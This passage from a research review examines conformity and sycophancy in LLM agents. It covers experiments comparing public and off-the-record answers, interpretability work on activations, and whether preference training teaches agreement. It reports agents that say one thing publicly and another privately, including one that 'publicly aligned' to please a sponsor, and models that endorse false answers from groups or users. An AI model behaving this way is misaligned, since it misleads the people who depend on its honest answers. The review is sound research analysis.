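YS then had a speaker admit to serious concerns and ask whether anyone else shared them. In seven models, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios. YS also tried a stronger message on four models, saying that an anonymous poll showed 80% of the group privately opposed the policy. If the agents had kept quiet for fear of standing out, this message should have led them to speak. Opposition rose by more than 30 points in 36% of scenarios for Llama and 25% for GPT-4o, but in none for Kimi. A vaguer remark that several people shared the concerns worked better on Llama and GPT-4o. Kimi's behaviour looks more like role-play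 or a fixed habit of polite agreement than a response to what the others might think.

It is also unclear whether the dissenters still disagreed at the end, because YS asked for their own views only before the discussion. Afterwards, YS asked three of the models to estimate what share of the group privately opposed the policy. Their average estimates ranged from 42% to 66%, but the true figure was 80%. The agents had apparently taken the others' public statements as evidence of their private views.

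### Off-the-record answers

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) collected public and private answers at the same point in a conversation. Two agents with opposing roles discussed whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave its decision once off the record and once publicly. Both prompts contained the same conversation, and only the public reply was added to it.

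With no added social context, the public and off-the-record decisions of the agent under study differed in 2.8% of turns. They differed in 39.9% when the prompt gave that agent a reason to stay on good terms with the other one, such as a past favour or a future evaluation, and in 0.5% when the added context instead supported the agent's own role. An off-the-record question therefore did not produce dissent by itself; the agent also had to have something to gain socially by agreeing or something to lose by disagreeing.

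In the promotion scenario, one agent wrote in its off-the-record answer that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still found the evidence insufficient. Public and off-the-record answers differed in about 9% of turns for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This is good evidence of normative conformity in the functional sense, because the answer changed with the audience while the information stayed the same. But compliance doesn't explain the whole shift, because the private answers sometimes changed too. Without added context, GPT-5.4 never agreed with the other agent in public or in private. When a future consequence was at stake, it agreed every time in public and a third of the time in private.

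Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not assume that the off-the-record answers reveal what a model believes. The model may be writing what a person with a sponsor would say in public and in confidence. The result also concerns one influential counterpart rather than a majority, and a model without an assigned career might behave differently.

### A false answer given in private

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the reverse pattern with questions of fact. Ten agents running on the same model spent 16 rounds discussing a question, such as the mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes. The correct answer was Dutch, but up to three agents had instructions to keep saying English. The other agents had only a name, an occupation and instructions to talk naturally. The experiment covered six models and used 143 questions chosen so that models almost never gave the false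 answer on their own.

After each round, the unscripted agents answered the question privately, in a separate call that included the last five rounds of conversation. Another model labelled each private answer true, false or unclear, and labelled each public message by whether it endorsed, rejected, hedged on or ignored the false answer. Huang and colleagues then paired each message with the agent's private answer after that round.

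Without scripted agents, 0.6% of agents ended on the false answer. One scripted agent raised this to 44.8% of the other agents, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of the turns that followed a scripted message, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Agents that still gave the true answer in private publicly endorsed the false one in just 2.3% of turns, so there was very little of the public agreement that compliance predicts.

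An agent could have changed its view between speaking and answering the private question, which would create a false mismatch. Huang and colleagues checked this by looking at agents that spoke last in a round and so saw no new messages before the private question. These agents gave the false answer publicly in 49.8% of turns and endorsed it privately in 22.0%, so timing explains little of the gap.

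The format of the answers may explain more, since the private question required a one-sentence answer while the chat instructions encouraged agents to compare views and ask questions. But the chat format alone doesn't explain why agents defended the true answer more often than the false one. Agents that privately held the true answer rejected the false one in 61.9% of their messages, while those that privately held the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3%.

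The private question also told agents to use their knowledge "and what was discussed", so they might have been summarising the chat. When Huang and colleagues instead asked agents what they believed and told them they were free to disagree, 86.4% of the false answers stayed false. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made no difference, so the agents weren't just staying consistent with their own earlier messages.

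These checks don't establish that the agents had accepted the false answer as evidence. The private prompt showed up to 15 messages from the scripted agents, so the answer could have been copied from those messages. A habit of agreeing could also persist without an audience, and the prompt never said that the answer was private.

### Is this minority influence?

Huang and colleagues compare their result to minority influence, which the psychologist Serge Moscovici made prominent. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, describe a 1969 experiment in which two confederates told four real participants that a series of blue slides were green. When the participants later took a colour test alone, they called more blue-green disks green than people usually do. The effect was stronger among those who had not gone along with the confederates in public.

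Moscovici and Personnaz argue that people who disagree with a majority compare their answer with everyone else's and wonder why they differ. In their view, people who face a persistent minority look at the object again to understand what the minority sees, but avoid siding with it openly. Their experiment tested the colour that people see on a white screen after looking at a slide. When a confederate's answer supposedly represented a minority, this afterimage shifted toward the one that a green slide would produce. It did not shift that way when the answer supposedly represented a majority. They called the evidence provisional. Another team found that a majority could also shift the afterimage, once the confederate had left.

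Later evidence weakens the parallel with Huang and colleagues' result. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarises a meta-analysis of 97 experiments on minority influence. When researchers asked directly about the minority's position, people agreed with it about equally in public and in private. Private agreement was greater only on indirect questions, where people were less aware of the connection to the minority's position. If a minority blamed companies for pollution, an indirect question might ask whether individuals were to blame. Huang and colleagues asked directly about the disputed fact, so the human studies don't predict the gap of 32 percentage points they found.

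Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, writes that later findings cast doubt on Moscovici's idea that minorities and majorities influence people through different processes. In groups that must reach a joint decision, minorities have often changed what people say publicly. Prislin's review finds that when minorities do prevail, they tend to do so through informational influence, by making the majority question whether its position is valid.

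The false answer would also often have looked like the more popular one to an agent reading the chat, even though the scripted agents were a minority. By a rough calculation from the published rates, between four and five of the ten messages in an average round supported the false answer, and about two rejected it.

*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) reports that a persistently biased minority also shifted the stated opinions of neutral agents, though these agents adopted the minority's way of arguing more than its position.

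### Why the results differ

| | YS | Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A policy or norm | A decision between two options | A fact |
| Source of the private view | Assigned by the prompt | Suggested by an assigned role | The model's own knowledge |
| Source of pressure | Four supporters and a claimed consensus | One influential counterpart | Three of ten agents |
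| Private question | Before the discussion | At every turn | After every round |
| Public conformity | Any statement that isn't opposed | The counterpart's decision | Explicit endorsement |

Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers scored public statements. YS counted neutral remarks as conformity, while Huang and colleagues counted only endorsements. Under YS's rule, agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment that privately held the true answer would have conformed in about 38% of turns instead of 2.3%, which is much closer to YS's range of 64% to 94% but still below it. In both experiments, agents often avoided saying what they would say in private.

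The source of the private view probably matters too. An assigned belief stays in the prompt, so an agent can repeat it whatever the others have said. A fact that the model learned in training has no such reminder, and the false answer in the conversation may displace it. Private views would therefore look more stable when the prompt supplies them than when they depend on the model's memory.

The subject of the question could have a similar effect. A neighbour's enthusiasm for electric leaf blowers is poor evidence that the plan is affordable, but opposing it might cause friction. Three people who confidently name someone's mother tongue provide some evidence, and correcting them would cause little friction. Public compliance should therefore be more common on policies, and private change more common on facts.

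It is less clear how much it matters whether the opposing group is a majority. YS's agents believed they were contradicting a majority, while Huang and colleagues' agents faced a minority whose answer was often the most common one in the chat. Huang and colleagues compared one scripted agent with three on the same questions, but the scripted agents never outnumbered the others, so the results don't show whether a real majority would get more public agreement.

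Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, used 480 cases with a correct decision, such as whether to approve a suspicious bank transfer, instead of assigning beliefs to the models. Models first decided in isolation, then made a public decision after reading ambiguous comments from colleagues. Accuracy fell in all nine models, most sharply in Qwen2.5 7B, from 77.0% to 29.2%. That model still scored 72.8% with neutral comments, so the presence of comments alone doesn't explain the drop. But the models never gave a private decision after reading the ambiguous comments, so the results don't show whether they took the comments as evidence or adjusted their answers for an audience.

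## What the model's internal activations show

A prompt can shape a model's private answer just as it shapes a public one, so some researchers look at the model's *activations*, the numbers each layer computes while the model produces an answer. If a model says Saturn but still computes Jupiter internally, it may only have gone along with the group. Models that adopt the group's wrong answer often still compute part of the correct one, but this is much weaker evidence of private disagreement than it seems.

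### How researchers read a layer

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a state, a list of thousands of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights turns the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next. Most of the studies below measure the state at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins.

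The numbers rarely mean anything individually, so researchers compare states. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one state from the other. The result is a *difference vector*, which records how the change moved the state. To compare two such vectors, a and b, they calculate

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1 because they differ only in length, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) score 0.

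A *lens* translates a state into words. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the final table of weights to an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer there. It works less well in early layers, which store information in a different form. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It corrects for this difference by estimating how a small change at each layer affects what the model writes then or later. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When they swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

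The swap is necessary because a word can appear in a lens without affecting how the model does the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, but the model still wrote in Spanish when it had to continue the text.

### A country that nobody mentions

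*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used the Jacobian lens to look inside models that had given in to a majority. In one example, the model is asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer Madrid, it has to work out that the basilica is in Spain. Three scripted agents then answer Rome. Both capitals are now in the prompt, so finding either one in the activations could just reflect the prompt. Spain is not mentioned anywhere, so if it appears in the activations, the model must have supplied it.

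For each model, Ni and Zou used one set of questions to choose the layers, question types and hypotheses, then preregistered those choices before testing the model on questions with different unstated links. They used only the 3% to 9% of candidate facts that the model could complete both step by step and as a whole. They then tested each of four open-weight models with the three agents on 476 to 668 questions that it had just answered correctly alone.

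Whenever a model gave in, Ni and Zou checked whether the unstated link was among the lens's 100 highest-ranked tokens, out of more than 128,000. They subtracted how often an unrelated control place appeared there, so a score of 0.85 means the link appeared 85 percentage points more often than the control. In a second preregistered experiment, they replaced the model's earlier answer with the words "(answer submitted)".

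| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Link score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Link score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When the first answer was visible, three of the four models still clearly showed a trace of the link after giving in. But the highest score comes from only 54 cases, and the traces are faint. When Ni and Zou counted only the ten highest-ranked tokens, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell to 0.12 and the others' to zero. On the same questions, every model showed the link less after giving in than when the other agents had agreed with it.

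The Sagrada Familia example also makes the result look more striking than it was. Three of the four models never switched their answers on questions about capitals. Most switches happened on questions about other kinds of fact, such as a person's country of birth, where the unstated link is the city.

### Hiding the first answer

Qwen3.5-4B conformed on 8% of the questions when its first answer was left in the conversation and on 89% when it was removed, with the same questions and the same statements from the other agents. This choice by researchers can therefore move a model's measured conformity rate from very low to very high. Rates from studies that differ on this point, such as Qu and colleagues' and Hussain and Nielbo's, may hardly be comparable.

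The rise is hard to attribute to approval, since hiding the answer didn't change who was watching. Copying is a more likely cause. In Qwen's prompt, the agents take turns completing the same sentence, so once Qwen's own line is hidden, every completed sentence ends with the wrong answer. The model could simply finish its own sentence the same way. Hiding the answer also removes the only statement in the prompt that supports the right one. Neither of these explains why Llama 3.1 8B, which used a chat format, conformed less often when its answer was hidden.

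All four models still showed the link without their first answer, so they don't need to retrieve it from that answer and can recompute it from the question.

### Checks that failed

Ni and Zou first tried to read the model's answer, a multiple-choice letter, from its activations. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell the model which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. The model's own letter should still have appeared in its activations, but it ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Because the method couldn't detect a disagreement they had created themselves, Ni and Zou turned to unstated links instead.

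They also report changing some rules during the study. No layers qualified when they counted only the top ten tokens, so they switched to the top 100. They also relaxed a validation check that Qwen3.6-27B would otherwise have narrowly failed. They made both changes before collecting the relevant test data. They dropped a planned extension to questions whose unstated link is a person after it failed its own criteria. They had predicted that a hidden first answer would leave a stronger trace of the link than no first answer, but this was true only of Gemma.

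In another control, which is more important for interpreting the results, Ni and Zou repeated the coordinator's instruction with the unstated-link questions, and the models obeyed almost every time. The link then scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other three models. Ni and Zou conclude that a low score doesn't show that a model has abandoned its view.

The same control is evidence against reading a high score as private dissent. The obedient models were only saying what the coordinator required, yet in three of the four models the link was weaker than when the model gave in to its peers. The score may depend more on whether the model works through the question than on whether it disagrees with its own reply.

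### Still represented or still believed?

Understanding the question may be enough to produce the link. A model can represent Spain while reading "the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", even if it then merely copies "Rome". Ni and Zou therefore go too far when they write that, in Kelman's terms, the Qwen models appear to show public compliance without private acceptance, though they acknowledge that their measure "does not show that the agent believes it".

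A reasoner who is sincerely persuaded could also retain the link. Suppose someone knows that a novelist was born in Kraków, so she answers Poland. Three people say Austria, and she remembers that Kraków was under Austrian rule for much of the nineteenth century. She changes her answer because of what they said but still believes the link. Even without such an explanation, she has to keep her own reasons in mind to weigh the others' answer against hers. Similarly, a model that initially assigns A a probability of 80%, then assigns B 74% after six fairly reliable people answer B, still assigns A 26%.

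Models that gave in also showed the link behind the *others'* answer more than models that had only seen that answer mentioned. This might mean they had partly adopted the others' reasoning. But a country is associated with many cities, so naming it could activate some of them without any reasoning. Ni and Zou had only 14 cases on capital questions, where Rome does imply Italy, and found no clear difference.

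The best evidence that the link still matters comes from changing the activations. Ni and Zou took models that had given in and added the link's direction to their activations. This restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they added the direction of an unrelated place. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the direction of the answer itself worked in all four models. The Qwen models can therefore still get from Spain to Madrid, but this does not rule out persuasion, because a model that had been persuaded might also return to Madrid after a forceful reminder of Spain. Ni and Zou also chose the most effective strength for the added direction after seeing the results.

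Ni and Zou let three copies of each model debate freely and tested whether the group decided better by counting answers read from the activations instead of stated answers. It should have if the activations held more accurate answers. After the first exchange, the most common stated answer was right at least as often as the most common answer read from the activations. For Qwen3.5-4B, the stated answer was right 76% of the time and the one from the activations 71%.

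As a control, researchers could give a model good reason to change its answer by showing it a reliable document that corrects the answer without mentioning the link. If the link persisted just as strongly after that, its persistence wouldn't be a sign of dissent.

### Two sentences, two vectors

Bito and colleagues used activations to test whether normative and informational conformity differ inside a model. They ran the fruit vote on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B. To get an audience vector, they subtracted the model's activations under a secret ballot from its activations under a named one. To get an information vector, they subtracted its activations when the other participants hadn't seen the room from its activations when they had.

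The cosine similarity between the two vectors was negative up to about layer 25 of 80 and rose quickly in the last five layers. Bito and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the two kinds of conformity differently in its earlier layers. They attribute the late rise to the final processing of the output and say the analysis is still under way.

However, any two different changes to a prompt would probably produce different vectors. The audience sentence is about names, votes and secrecy and comes in the system message, while the information sentence is about a room's wall colour and lighting and comes among the details of the vote. Naming the ballot also makes the prompt six words longer, while the two versions of the information sentence are the same length. The vectors from early layers may reflect only these differences. Incidental wording could also make the similarity negative,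 rather than just close to zero, for example because the negations fall in different places.

The missing control is a set of paraphrases. If the model has a direction for being watched, vectors from differently worded sentences about an audience should resemble one another more than they resemble vectors from sentences about what the others know. Pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as whether the meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, would show how much similarity to expect by chance. Researchers would also need to add the audience vector to a secret-ballot prompt and see whether the model then votes with the others. Without that test, the vectors represent the prompt's content but may have nothing to do with why the model conformed.

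### Agreeing with true and false claims

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, intervened on activations. A user claimed, for example, that 18 − 12 is 5 or that it is 6. The researchers called the model's agreement sycophantic if the claim was false and genuine if it was true. They used only problems that the model could reliably solve alone, and computed a difference vector for each kind of agreement.

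In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two vectors were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Adding the sycophantic vector raised agreement with false claims by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed the other measured behaviours by about one point at most. Other models showed the same pattern. The effect was much smaller on harder questions involving common misconceptions, where subtracting the vector lowered agreement with false claims from 49.8% to 45.3% and adding it raised agreement to 52.7%.

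These results are more convincing than a comparison of vectors alone, because they show that the directions affect behaviour. But the two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the model's reply is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues read the state at the end of the reply, after the model had already written the false or correct sum. Suppose a model has a single direction *a* for agreeing and a separate direction *t* for saying something true, at right angles to it. Genuine agreement would then be *a* + *t*, sycophantic agreement would be *a* − *t*, and their similarity would be

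(|a|² − |t|²) ÷ (|a|² + |t|²)

This gives 0.99 if *t* is 7% as long as *a* and 0.07 if it is 93% as long. The observed split could therefore appear when the model begins to represent that a sum is false, even if it has only one way of agreeing.

This could also explain why the intervention was selective. Adding *a* − *t* pushes the model toward agreement and away from the truth. Both pushes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right.

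The distinction between sycophantic and genuine agreement differs from the one between informational and normative conformity. A model that followed a wrong claim because the source seemed reliable would count as sycophantic, while a model that agreed with a true claim out of habit would count as genuine. The experiments also involved a single user rather than a majority.

### Where the wrong answer takes over

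In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to track which answer a model favoured at each layer. They gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, sometimes with a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". Llama 3.1 8B showed little preference for any option in the first ten layers. It came to favour the correct answer in later layers when the user gave no opinion, but turned toward the user's answer between about layers 16 and 19 when the user gave one.

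Wang and colleagues report that, under the user's influence, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". The word "overridden" in their title suggests that the model first settles on the correct answer and then abandons it. Their finding fits compliance less well than the title implies, because there is no sign of a settled answer that differs from the one the model gives. However, Ni and Zou's failed check shows that a lens can miss an answer the model has, so the finding doesn't prove that the model had no such answer.

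Wang and colleagues then used *activation patching*, which replaces the model's internal state in one run with the state from another. Swapping states between prompts with and without the opinion changed how often the model agreed with the user, in both directions. But in Llama they swapped the state at layer 32, the last layer, where it already contains the answer the model is about to give. The swap confirms that this state determines the answer but doesn't explain how the opinion influenced the state.

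They also found that models agreed less with a professor referred to as "they" than with a user who claimed to be a professor. Because the stated expertise was the same, this comparison is closer to a test of normative influence, much like Atwell and colleagues' comparison of a user with a third person. The two wordings produced different activations in the final layers, but any change in wording would generally do that.

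Kumarappan and Mujoo's *Not Just RLHF* (2026) patched earlier layers of the same model and used a group instead of one user. A panel of three named AI models argued for the same wrong answer, and the prompt then stated that all three agreed. Replacing the model's internal state with one from a run without the panel had no effect at layers 10 to 12, but from layer 18 onward it restored 97% of the lost probability of the correct answer. The wrong answer overtook the right one at about layer 17, within the range that Wang and colleagues found for a single user. A group and a single user may influence this model in a similar way, though different processes can also occur at the same depth.

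Kumarappan and Mujoo then looked for the internal features that the panel had changed most. Resetting 100 of them to their usual values lowered the probability of the panel's wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points. Resetting only the features that the panel had weakened lowered it by 15.6 points, while resetting only the strengthened ones had almost no effect. They conclude that group pressure mainly suppresses normal reasoning and doesn't switch on a separate mechanism for agreeing. But the correct answer gained only 3.5 points, and the rest went to the other two wrong options. The reset therefore weakened the panel's answer without restoring much of the model's own reasoning.

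They also traced the panel's effect to *attention*, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. A model would need attention either to use the panel's arguments as evidence or just to copy the panel's answer letter, so this result doesn't show which one happened.

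## Whether training teaches agreement

If models have a learned tendency to agree, it could come from imitating text in which people give way to a group, or from rewards for answers that raters preferred. A model that imitates conforming people should already conform as a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. Training on raters' preferences comes later, so if it is the main cause, base models should conform little and instruction-tuned models much more.

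Instruction tuning usually has several steps, and raters' preferences matter in only some of them. Developers typically start by training the model on example answers, then use *preference training*, which rewards the kinds of answers that raters prefer. Some add a final step that rewards correct answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum. Comparing a base model with the finished model therefore measures the combined effect of all these steps.

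### What raters reward

The idea that raters teach models to agree comes largely from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four writing tasks. To find its source, they examined existing data on which answers people prefer, and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and *reward models*, which developers train to predict raters' choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Selecting answers that a reward model scored highly sometimes led to less truthful and more sycophantic answers.

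Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such rewards make a model agree more. Suppose a user states a false belief, and each possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. In the idealized form of preference training,

odds of agreeing afterwards = odds beforehand × (average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers) ÷ (average of e^(βr) over correcting answers)

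where r is an answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. If a model agrees 20% of the time, agreeing always earns one point more than correcting, and β is 2, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and the model ends up agreeing 65% of the time. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time, it would end up at 0.7%. Preference training can therefore greatly strengthen an existing tendency to agree, but it has little effect on questions where the model almost never agrees to begin with.

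Shapira and colleagues then compared how public reward models scored answers that agreed with a user's factual error and answers that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. A model trained against a learned reward was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

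This is good evidence that preference training can increase agreement with users. But the same reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, so the effect of a whole training run depends on which prompts it uses and how much the rewards differ. All the prompts also concerned the user's own belief, and none involved a group.

### Base models under a majority

Zhu and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. As in their tests of uncertainty, the other participants unanimously gave a wrong answer. Tuning reduced conformity in all four families. The drop was large in Llama and Gemma and small in the other two, which had conformed little as base models. Tuning also made Llama less sycophantic toward a single user. When the user wrote that they trusted a wrong answer, the base model agreed in 63.2% of cases and the tuned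 model in 25.2%.

Zhu and colleagues tested each version on questions it had answered correctly, so the base and tuned versions faced different sets of questions. Kumarappan and Mujoo avoided this problem by using only questions that both versions answered correctly with high confidence. They put four model families under three kinds of pressure from a panel of other models. The base version conformed at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

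If conformity falls after tuning, raters' approval can't be its original source, because base models conform before any rater has judged their answers. Approval could still increase it. For instance, training on example answers might cut conformity from 60% to 20%, and preference training might then raise it to 30%. The finished model would conform less than its base model even though raters had taught it to conform more. Kumarappan and Mujoo are therefore right that preference training isn't needed for conformity, but their comparison doesn't show that preference training itself reduces it.

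The fall doesn't establish the imitation route either. In Zhu and colleagues' prompts, several participants give the same answer and the model continues as the next participant. A base model might repeat the answer because people in such transcripts give way, because people who agree are usually right, or because repeated text tends to continue. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's study, the base version of Qwen gave in to the panel in 4.8% of cases when the panel's arguments appeared in the user's message, but in 92.0% when they appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies. This result is especially hard to explain by imitation of people who give way. A more natural explanation for the higher figure is that the model was continuing what appeared to be its own answer.

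Researchers could test for imitation more directly by giving a base model the same six answers in different kinds of text, such as the minutes of a tense staff meeting and a stack of separately completed exam papers. A model that imitates conforming people should follow the answers more in the meeting minutes. But the answers in the exam papers would also look more independent, so researchers would have to add to the minutes that people had written down their answers separately before the meeting.

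### More confidence or less pressure

A model can also conform less after tuning without becoming any less inclined to agree. Suppose a base model assigns the right answer a probability of 90%, and a group shifts the log-odds toward a wrong answer by 3. The probability of the right answer falls to 31%, so the model switches. After tuning, the model assigns the right answer a probability of 99.9%, and the same group shifts the log-odds by 5. The group now has more influence, but the probability of the right answer only falls to 87%, so the model keeps its answer.

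In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) separately measured how strongly a model favors the correct answer at the start and how far added text pushes it toward a wrong one. They tested 56 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, each choosing between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In some prompts, the added text attributed the wrong answer to a majority, an expert or the user. On the same questions, tuning lowered the share of correct answers lost to the added text from 23.3% to 16.3%. The typical tuned model started out 10.75 further toward the right answer in log-odds than its base version, and the added text pushed it about 2.67 further toward the wrong one.

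That larger push may not mean a stronger tendency to agree. Tuned models generally give more extreme probabilities, and when De Marez and colleagues adjusted for this, they found no reliable difference in how easily base and tuned models could be pushed. They attribute the benefit of tuning almost entirely to greater confidence in the truth. The comparison used only 87 distinct questions, and the benefit depended on model size. Tuned models held out better in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

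A lower conformity rate after tuning is weak evidence against a learned tendency to agree. Researchers would need to report both how often the model switched answers and how far the group moved its probabilities.

### Cues that share attention heads

Gupta and colleagues traced how the influence of a misleading cue changes through successive steps of training. They found that four cues share *attention heads*, the separate units that make up each layer's attention. The cues were a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, and an earlier example of the same question with the wrong answer.

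Gupta and colleagues found these heads by resetting individual heads to the output they had without the cue and ranking them by how many wrong switches this reversed. In three models, resetting the eight highest-ranked heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the switches in a test set, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The heads were already present in base models. When they copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into a tuned model, it followed cues about as often as before.

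Prompt format explains much of the apparent difference between base and tuned models. Base models often can't answer questions laid out as a chat, so they have few correct answers to switch from. When Gupta and colleagues used plain text, which both versions can read, tuning lowered the rate of switching in four of six models. A base model trained on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading cue, followed cues in chat format as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 examples of code had nearly the same effect. A model can therefore start following suggestions in a chat without any reward for agreement or any example of it.

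To isolate the effect of the last training stage, Gupta and colleagues used two model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, whose developers had published versions from different stages of training. They compared each model after preference training with the final version, which had gone through further reinforcement learning. Cues had more influence on the final version in 12 of 13 tests. The exception was a test on the largest model, whose weights had barely changed during the extra training. Gupta and colleagues also ran each version of two smaller models with the other version's attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved the influence of a user's suggestion 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

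The rewards in this last step came from automatic checks of correctness rather than from raters, so something other than raters' approval must have strengthened the response to cues. The comparison began after preference training, so it doesn't measure what raters had already contributed. None of the cues was a claimed consensus, though a group's influence may work through similar parts of the model. One of the most important heads in Tulu 3 8B is in layer 17, and Kumarappan and Mujoo traced a panel's influence to attention in layers 14 to 18 of another model built on the same base.

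### Pleasing a user and agreeing with strangers

Even if raters teach models to agree with users, this doesn't by itself explain why a model would follow six strangers who say Saturn is the largest planet. The user who asked the question hasn't expressed an opinion and may prefer the right answer. For the rater account to work, the model must also either take the strangers' answer to be what the user believes, or extend its habit of agreeing with users to anyone whose answer appears in the prompt.

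One of Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparisons counts against the idea that the model mistakes the strangers' view for the user's. Their tuned Llama model gave in 75.8% of the time when the panel's arguments were in the user's message, and 98.0% when the same arguments arrived as the output of a software tool. If the model were mistaking the view for the user's, moving the arguments out of the user's message should have lowered the rate. But the model may also treat a tool's output as more reliable, which could have hidden a smaller effect from a tendency to agree with the user.

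Users don't consistently influence models more than other people do. In Atwell and colleagues' test, a user's opinion moved models further than a third person's. But De Marez and colleagues found that a very sure user overturned 47% of correct answers, while a random person's testimonial overturned 46%, an expert 55% and a majority 21%. Instruction tuning reduced the effect of users' beliefs by 9.1 percentage points and that of outside endorsements by 6.3. If tuning had mainly taught models to please users, the effect of users' beliefs should have grown, or at least fallen less than that of outside endorsements.

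Ni found that a wrong note from a professor or the session organiser misled the model about 10 points more often than one from another participant. The gap between these two kinds of authority was less than two points, whereas a model that had learned to please whoever gives it instructions should have followed the organiser much more than the professor.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether the habit spreads. Kumar and Chopra attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. In seven of eight models, the source overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers, and in most of them it had more influence than the user. They then computed a difference vector for each kind of endorsement and removed that direction from the activations. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage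 points, in the share of wrong answers the models accepted.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong source | Wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen and GPT-OSS, the user and source directions each mainly affected their own kind of endorsement, so training that stops a model deferring to users might leave its deference to other sources largely intact. The separation is less clear in OLMo, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions were also nearly parallel in all these models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.90. When Kumar and Chopra added a direction computed from source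 endorsements to GPT-OSS during longer conversations, the model gave in to persistent users in 91% of cases, up from 39%. These results suggest that models have a shared response to all endorsements and an additional response that depends on who made them.

A shared response would allow a habit learned from users to spread to strangers, but it doesn't show that this happened. Nobody appears to have trained two copies of a model, only one of them rewarded for agreeing with users, and compared how often each follows a claimed consensus when the user has stated no view. A verified source is also a poor substitute for six strangers, because the word "verified" is itself a reason to believe the answer.

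Comparing released models is an easier check. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far 18 models' expressed support for a claim moves with the user's apparent belief. A score of 20 means that it moves about a fifth as far as the user's belief does. In ordinary conversation, flagship models in August 2026 ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 when users set a task that took the claim for granted, so a low score in conversation doesn't mean a model never defers to users. If models that score near zero in conversation still follow an uninformative majority in the same kind of conversation, a habit of pleasing users is unlikely to be the main cause.

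## A combined test, and how existing studies measure up

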